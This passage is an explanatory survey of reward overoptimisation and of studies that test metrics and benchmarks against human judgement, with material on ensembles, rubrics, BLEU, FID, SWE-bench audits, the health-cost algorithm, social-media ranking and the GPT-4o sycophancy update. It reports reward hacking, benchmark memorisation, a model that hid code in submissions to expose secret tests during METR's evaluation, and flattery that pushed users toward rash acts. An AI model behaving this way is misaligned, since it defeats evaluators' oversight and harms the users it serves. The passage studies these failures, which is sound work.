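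They then trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. In this made-up example, an honest answer competes with answers that exploit errors in the reward models:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
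| Fools all five | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The mean ranks the answer that only one model overrates above the honest answer, while the two cautious rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the honest one.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation when selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers, but the mean overoptimised when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, prevented the remaining overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance.

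Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group, the models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

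This made pretraining a useful source of variety. When the largest of these reward models selected Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model this often:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that share a pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

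Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as the cautious rules or better, and taking the lowest score was generally the worst choice. Reinforcement learning with ensembles from different pretraining runs rarely led to overoptimisation as measured by the larger reward model, but a separate language model used to evaluate the outputs detected more. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

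Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data, but roughly 50% of the answers the model gave after training on the ensemble's reward. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

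The two studies differ partly because they count different things as errors. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which created no pattern for all five models to learn. They treated any habits of their gold model as the truth. Human raters have habits, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and a reward model can extend these far beyond the lengths in its training data. In the variance formula, this means that the members' errors are correlated, so adding more members of the same kind can't average them away.

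Developers have since tried ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one large network with many small output layers and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the early versions of these ensembles varied only the fine-tuning, so they lacked the variety that had helped most.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

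Moskovitz and colleagues tested constraints on rewards that measure different things. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how well the wording matched the real reply, allowing for synonyms. The other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as the true objective.

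When the model was trained on either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. The reward's value at that peak is called its *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the researchers also fitted a surface that predicted the true score from both. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values, which worked better as limits than the two separate proxy points.

Their two best methods kept the language model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. Both did better than a weighted sum whose weights had been tuned over the same number of runs. The version that held the rewards exactly at their proxy points did slightly better than the one that let them go higher. This version was also more stable than the weighted sum when training ran three times as long, because the best fixed weights depend on when training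 stops.

Limits set 10% too low made the true score level off early, and limits set 10% too high led to overoptimisation, so a developer has to know the proxy points fairly accurately. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the limits during a single run, using occasional measurements of the true score, which saved a lot of computation. They caution that the range of workable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

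The experiment used the same automatic score to set the limits and evaluate the results, so it can't show whether that score overrates unusual wording. It does show that constraints can be an efficient way to use a trusted measurement, which is valuable when each measurement requires human readers.

Later papers have used simpler versions of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used it as a baseline with a single reward model, and again found the limit by comparison with a gold model. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same formula but fixes the multipliers in advance. This makes them ordinary weights again, and the method no longer solves a constrained problem, as the paper acknowledges.

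### Testing the soft "and"

Wang and colleagues proposed adding log-sigmoids of rewards as a soft "and", and tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best result. They scored the answers with a larger reward model and counted an answer as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria.

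The transformed rewards did clearly better overall than the weighted sum. At low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to combining the objectives with a logical "and". The advantage grew at high divergence because the weighted sum suffered from reward hacking. In separate experiments with one reward at a time, the transformation made two shortcuts less common: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Under the transformation, an answer that already beats the reference gains very little from these shortcuts.

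The reference value has to suit the prompt. Using the log-sigmoid with the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards. Subtracting a prompt-specific reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts, because this shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

The definition of a win somewhat favours the new method, because it too requires an answer to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who would accept a slightly less harmless answer in return for a much more helpful one would score the two methods differently. The judge was also trained on the same kind of comparisons as the reward models, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments this hid some of the overoptimisation. The new method also still needed something like weights, in the form of reference values. The best weighted sum in reinforcement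 learning gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so Wang and colleagues set a higher reference value for helpfulness in the new method. They say that their choices are probably not optimal.

### Rubrics and current practice

Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics to combine criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubrics as a generalisation of checkable rewards, since checking whether a mathematical answer is correct is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion. With more criteria, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, and criteria describing bad behaviours can have negative weights.

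*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when points are added together, easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for translating the aspirin leaflet gives 5 points for keeping the prohibition and 2 points for each of five style criteria. A translation with perfect style that reverses the prohibition gets 10 points out of 15, while one that keeps the prohibition but meets only two style criteria gets 9. Grouping criteria so that all of them must be met to earn any points prevents this. But if all six form one group, both translations get 0, and the model no longer learns that one is better.

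*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses such a strict rule to combine checks on format, length and novelty. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is the lowest of the three. This is workable with three simple checks. If a model passes each one independently half the time, one answer in eight gets a reward, but with ten checks only about one in a thousand would. The reward also doesn't measure anything the checks omit, such as whether a character is convincing.

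*PEARL* (2026) adds rewards instead. It trains a model to turn a problem described in words into a program that a solver can run. The model gets up to 0.3 points for correct formatting, plus a reward if the solver's result matches the known answer. The paper calls this match a practical proxy, because a program can get the right number while misrepresenting the problem, for instance by leaving out a limit that happens not to affect the answer. Rubrics can help with such cases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining checkable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone, and work that used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

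Even an unweighted sum of rewards depends on how the rewards are scaled. Many current methods generate a group of answers to each prompt and measure each answer's reward relative to the group's average and spread. GDPO, a method mentioned in *Rubric Dropout*, does this separately for each type of reward. Suppose that in a group of ten answers, five are correct and nine have the right format. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so after scaling, a correct answer scores 2 points more than an incorrect one, while the right format scores about 3.3 points more than the wrong one. Without scaling, the two differences would be equal. The scaling makes rare failures count for more, which may or may not be what the developer wants.

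Other recent methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable defects and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors during training to revise criteria and reweight groups of them, while trying to preserve the original requirements. Rubric Dropout found that rubric rewards can rise and then decay on unfamiliar tasks, so it keeps the criteria but scores a random selection of them at each step. If all criteria have equal weight and the number scored is fixed, the expected reward is the same as without dropout, so the objective has the same gaps and any benefit must come from how training proceeds.

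Revising a rubric also doesn't correct biases in the judge that applies it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists biases towards long answers, flattery and answers that claim success. If one judge scores every criterion, these biases can affect all the scores, much like shared errors in a reward ensemble.

### What the rules can and cannot fix

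Ensembles delay overoptimisation by reducing the gain from an error that only one reward model makes, and log-sigmoid rewards delay it by reducing the gain from raising an already good score. Both have much less effect on errors that all the rewards share. A KL penalty also delays overoptimisation, but mainly by slowing the whole process. Constraints prevent it only when someone has measured where to stop.

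Adding a criterion often just replaces one problem with another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training for summary quality made summaries too long, while training for factual accuracy made them too short. Adding the two rewards together might produce summaries of a sensible length. But copying whole sentences from the source would probably score well on both, so the model might copy even more than before. The combination is still worth trying if someone reads the summaries afterwards.

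With each of these methods, a person still has to choose either the weights or the measure used to select them, but this is easier than supplying the reward itself. A developer who trains nine models with different weights and collects 200 human ratings of each needs 1,800 ratings, while reinforcement learning can require a score for each of millions of answers. Choosing among only nine models also gives little opportunity to exploit the raters' mistakes. The developer has to repeat the comparison when the rewards change, because a new term can weaken an existing safeguard, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

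Ratings of whole answers can show which balance of helpfulness and safety people prefer on average, but whoever sets the weights still has to decide how much risk to one user is acceptable for the convenience of others.

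## Studies that check metrics and benchmarks against human judgement

Researchers can also use human ratings to check whether a metric is trustworthy. They score the outputs of many systems with the metric, have people rate the same outputs, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

The simplest measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so a metric that matches the raters' order on 36 of them has an accuracy of 80%. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

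A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which systems the researchers compare. Suppose the systems' average human ratings have a standard deviation of 10, and the metric equals the rating plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is then 0.89. If the systems are closer in quality, and their ratings have a standard deviation of only 2, the correlation falls to 0.37. Developers usually need to choose between systems of similar quality.

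A more serious weakness is that a metric's correlation with human judgement, measured on existing systems, may not hold for new systems that developers have tuned to the metric, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

A metric can disagree with people for three different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The score varies by chance | The ranking changes on a new sample and settles as the sample grows |
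| Omission | The score leaves out something people care about | People keep preferring certain lower-scoring outputs, however large the sample, and can name what the others lack |
| Exploitability | The score can rise without the quality that usually comes with it | Agreement is worse for systems tuned to the metric, or the outputs reveal a shortcut |

An omission is not always exploitable. A translation score that ignores page layout doesn't reward a system for spoiling the layout.

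### What BLEU measures

Let $p_n$ be the share of a translation's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference, counted over a whole test set. BLEU is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4},$$

where $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ the length of the reference. The first factor penalises translations that are too short. Developers usually multiply the result by 100.

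A system might translate a leaflet of 100 six-word sentences and match the reference exactly in the first 99. The reference for the last sentence is "the patient must not take aspirin". The leaflet's BLEU score is 99.5 if the system drops the "not", but 99.1 if it writes the correct paraphrase "aspirin is forbidden for this patient". More text would not fix this kind of error, because BLEU does not measure meaning.

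BLEU's agreement with human judgement also depends on the quality of the reference translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared language pairs with good references to pairs with poor ones, which human raters had ranked below the output of several translation systems. (WMT is an annual conference that runs contests for translation systems and for metrics.) BLEU's agreement with people was about 0.15 lower in the pairs with poor references, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

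In the same study, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points is enough for an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but the gap has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. Google's researchers gained only 0.81 points by training on a reward close to BLEU, so it is not very surprising that their raters saw no improvement.

### Learned metrics and the systems tuned to them

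COMET is one of the most used learned metrics. Like BLEURT, it was trained on human ratings, but it also uses the source text. For several years such metrics agreed with people better than BLEU did, but in the 2025 study COMET agreed with people less well than BLEU. To check whether tuning explained this result, Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison without the translation systems that had probably been tuned to metrics. The table shows a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each difference is.

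| Metric | What it uses | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A general language model's judgement | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | Shared runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of words | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | A network trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | A network trained on ratings, given only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

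COMET improved by 0.06 and BLEU hardly changed, as one would expect if developers had tuned their systems to COMET and not to BLEU. This was not a controlled experiment, because the remaining systems were mostly general language models and public translation services, which may differ from the others in more than their tuning. But if the remaining systems were simply easier to rank, BLEU should have improved too.

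The last row is odd because Sentinel-cand gained more than COMET, even though it is deliberately built so that it can't compare the translation with anything, and presumably nobody tunes a system to it. One explanation is that the two networks, which have similar origins, both give high scores to text that looks well translated. Tuning to COMET would then also distort the scores of metrics that the developers never used.

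Even without the tuned systems, COMET only matched BLEU. Lavie and colleagues list several possible reasons, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages. Some systems translated into the wrong script or dialect, and the automatic filter that chose systems for human rating had flagged no major problems with them.

In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system writes many candidate translations and picks the one that a metric scores as most similar to the rest. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) found that the chosen translations overfit the metric used to choose them, and that larger pools of candidates made this worse. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B came first by automatic metrics but not by human ratings, probably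 because it had picked its outputs with COMET. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all systems submitted that year, except obviously bad outliers, instead of using metrics to drop the weak ones.

General language models now lead comparisons of how well translation metrics agree with human judgement. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reprints scores from the 2026 metrics contest that average this agreement on whole systems and on single passages. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, chrF 0.746 and COMET22 0.736. Language models led on both whole systems and single passages, whereas in 2025 they had ranked systems well but done poorly on passages. However, the 2026 contest used a different measure for passages, and the reprinted results cover only eight translation directions.

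Tencent also tested its own metric, in which language models score translations against a rubric. When ten professional annotators scored the same translation, their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of the metric. Tencent concludes that the metric is far more consistent than people, but the comparison is uneven because it compares ten different people with ten runs of the same two models. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a metric that gave every translation 70 points would have a standard deviation of zero.

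The more useful test was how often the metric and the annotators preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. The metric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of pairs, and the annotators on 54.7% on average. That is a real advantage for the metric, particularly as the experts had started from the annotators' own scores, but the metric still disagreed with the experts on about two pairs in five.

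Most of this evidence comes from WMT's own texts. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier tests on other kinds of text had also changed the translation systems or the annotators, so nobody could tell whether the text or the raters had caused a disagreement. They collected 18,800 human annotations of errors to separate the two effects.

### Images: FID and human raters

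The standard score for image generators is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns every picture into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these numbers for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

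When each picture is described by a single number, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The data in the earlier example has one cluster at −10 and another at +10. The wide Gaussian gets a perfect score of 0 because its mean and standard deviation match the data's, even though most of its samples fall between the clusters. The narrow Gaussian, which draws perfect samples from one of the clusters, scores about 182.

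Two features of FID need testing: its summary by averages and covariances, and its choice of network. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein and colleagues (2023) had people try to tell generated pictures from real ones, then compared the results with 17 metrics. No metric correlated strongly with the human results. People found pictures from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID did not reflect this. Differences in the variety of the generated pictures didn't explain the gap. Stein and colleagues trace part of it to the Inception network that FID uses, and they recommend a network trained on pictures without class labels.

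*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) showed that FID can be lowered considerably without making generated pictures look better. FID compares generated pictures with real ones using Inception, a network trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet, which include bow ties and seat belts but not faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by selecting generated pictures so that Inception's top classes occurred as often as they did among the real ones. A generator that starts from a network trained on ImageNet may get a lower FID for the same reason, without anyone intending it.

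FID also doesn't penalise copying, so a program that returned stored training pictures would score almost perfectly. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) proposes three separate scores instead of one: the share of generated items that resemble typical real ones, the share of real items that the typical generated ones cover, and the share of generated items that are not copies. It reports that some well-known models do well on the first two because they memorise real examples. The third score may matter most for medical records, where a copy exposes a patient's data.

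These findings matter for the diffusion experiments described earlier, which mostly reported FID. The improvement from 13.51 to 3.17 is too large to dismiss, but it is much less certain that anyone would notice the improvement from 1.85 to 1.68.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers check a reward model by giving it pairs of answers and counting how often it scores the better one higher. RewardBench, released in 2024, made this a standard test. Its accuracy measures agreement with the people who chose the better answers, but developers want to know how good a language model trained on the scores will be.

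A reward model can have high accuracy on pairs and still make the errors that training exploits. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that one answer in every thousand is bad but gets a huge score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But if a developer uses the model to select the best of 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that the selected answer is one of the overrated ones.

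*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the quality of the resulting language model, using a synthetic gold reward as the ground truth. The correlation was positive but weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that equally accurate reward models can disagree.

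Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model tends to write. The same reward model may work well for training another language model if it gives that model's answers more widely spaced scores. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show how well a reward model will work for every language model.

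Better benchmarks, such as RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025), have helped. It uses new prompts and mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Its scores correlated closely with the results of best-of-n selection. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Developers can use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but they should choose among the good ones by training a language model with each and having people compare the answers.

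### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench scores models with program tests, which look more objective than ratings of prose. The model gets a bug report from an open-source Python project and changes the code, which is then run against tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI later audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report.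 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. In one such case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, and amounts to about 82 flawed problems out of the full 500, or 16.4%. If the rest were sound and no model could pass a flawed problem honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

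But some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning referred from memory to the release notes that contained the missing detail. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so each had been trained on part of the benchmark. Such memorisation raises a model's score without improving its ability to fix new bugs, even if no developer intended it.

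Because the audit began with o3's failures, it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct code but likely to miss tests that accept bad code. OpenAI's next audit looked for both problems in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated review with a final human check classified 200 of the tasks (27.4%) as broken, while a separate group of engineers classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

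The engineers found tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the 4.1% found by the automated review. These lenient tests don't fully explain the high scores. By the automated review's figures, 23.3% of the tasks are broken in other ways, so a model that failed all of those and passed every other task, including the lenient ones, would score 76.7%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks by guessing or remembering what the description left out, unless reviewers were too quick to call them broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

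Sound tests can still omit much of what a programmer wants. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of cases, but on reading it METR judged none of it ready to merge into the project. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical change that had passed the tests.

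Results from eighteen tasks and one long-superseded model can't give a reliable rate for current systems. But automated tests of behaviour clearly don't measure whether others can maintain the code. Passing the tests still has some value, since half an hour of repairs may be much less work than writing the change from scratch.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

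The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the tasks' rules more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, two fail honestly and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluators discard those attempts. The same choice had a much larger effect on the time horizon, as METR (2026) reported:

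| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three faults contribute to these figures. The wide intervals are partly noise, and more long tasks would narrow them. The three estimates differ because of the exploits, and more tasks with the same bugs would not make them agree. Each rule for scoring the exploits also leaves something out. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for programming skill that the model may not have. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative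 long tasks, and would give a fair estimate only if the model was equally likely to cheat on tasks it could and could not solve.

METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for someone who wants to use the model, because an employer can't use a program that only appears to work. But the 11.3-hour figure could be a serious underestimate for someone judging how dangerous a model might be. Every figure also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, since undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

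METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. That is probably the best anyone could do with the available evidence, but those other scores are reassuring only if the model had fewer opportunities to cheat on them. To measure the model's abilities better, METR would have to repair the exploited tasks and run them again.

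## Observations of systems in use and investigations of incidents

A faulty proxy in a deployed system can affect which patients get extra care or what millions of people read, whereas a model that exploits a flaw in a benchmark mainly misleads the people who trust its score. Cases from real use can also reveal gaps between proxy and task that nobody thought to test for.

Observations of systems in use and investigations of incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. There is usually no second hospital or website that ran the same system with a different objective, so other causes are hard to rule out. People often disagree about what the system was for, and much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes. But one can still ask whether a better criterion, less optimisation or closer observation would have prevented the harm.

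### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial algorithms to identify who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that affected millions of people. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and health systems used that prediction as a score for medical need.

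Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because access to care is unequal.

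Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a doctor every month and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $5,000. A perfect forecast of costs gives the first patient the higher score. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. The failure was in using cost as a proxy for need. More data, a better-fitting model or less optimisation would not have helped, because the algorithm would still have been predicting costs.

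Changing the target helped when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same records and varied nothing else. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate, better-known calculation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it does not measure the effect of the new target.

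The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still get scores that are too low. The intended task also depends on the organisation's goal. An insurer that wants to reduce its spending might consider cost the right target, while a hospital that wants to do the most good needs to know how much the programme would help each patient.

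Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the system's scores with patients' health. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed it, because the system predicted costs accurately.

### Engagement in place of value

A social network can't directly observe whether people value what they read, so its ranking system typically optimises *engagement*, meaning clicks, shares, likes and similar actions. But people click on things that annoy them as well as things they enjoy. If a user clicks on 12% of insulting political posts and 8% of posts from friends, ranking by clicks puts the insulting posts first, even if the user would rather see the posts from friends.

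Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), following a study plan they had registered in advance. They asked users about tweets the algorithm had picked for them and tweets from a feed that showed the newest first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected.

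The chronological feed acts as a control, which makes this audit stronger than most field evidence. But the audit compares two selections of tweets at a single point in time, so it can't show how months of reading either feed would affect someone.

Milli and colleagues also examined ranking the feed by people's stated preferences. This would reduce the amount of angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might reinforce echo chambers. Stated preferences also contain errors, since people may claim to want more serious news than they would read.

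Whether engagement failed as a proxy depends on whose aims count. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* reports that Facebook's researchers found its ranking favoured posts with emoji reactions, especially angry ones. Such posts kept people on the site, which was the key to Facebook's business, so engagement may have been quite a good proxy for selling advertisements. But the company's data scientists also confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content.

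A recommender can also change the behaviour it is scored on. Suppose a user clicks on 11% of gardening posts and 10% of angry ones, and each angry post they see raises their chance of clicking on the next angry one by 0.1 percentage points. A system that maximises the next click shows only gardening posts and gets 11 clicks per 100 posts. A system that maximises clicks over all 100 posts shows only angry ones and gets about 15. By the end, the user clicks on nearly 20% of angry posts, so the click data seem to show that the user preferred angry posts all along.

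Less optimisation would help in this example, because a system that plans only one click ahead gains nothing from changing the user. It might not help with writers, who have a reason to produce more angry posts if those reach more readers. The chronological feed would then contain more angry posts too, so comparing it with the ranked feed, as Milli and colleagues did, would understate the effect of the ranking.

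To measure these effects, someone would have to randomly assign people to different feeds for months and ask how they felt about what they read. Usually only the company that runs the feed can do this on a large scale. Changes in what writers produce would be even harder to measure, because people with different feeds would still read many of the same writers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

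In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. This is the clearest public case of a combined objective failing in use, since OpenAI explained how it had trained the model and why its checks had missed the problem.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

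OpenAI did not publish the weights, but made-up scores show how this can happen:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 25% of the weight on ratings | Total with 50% on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as user ratings have less than 40% of the weight. If two changes each move 25% of the weight towards whatever pleases users, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

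Before release, OpenAI evaluated the combined model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, yet no test in the release process measured it. The company decided to trust the positive signals from users and completed the release on 25 April.

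The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used. If users rate agreeable answers highly, the training score and the test result can both improve while the advice gets worse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up for a reply that supports a rash decision stays in the data even if the user regrets the decision a week later.

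Programmer Simon Willison called this first account "relatively thin" in a blog post (2025). The second is much fuller but still leaves the cause uncertain. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, or any experiment that removed one change at a time.

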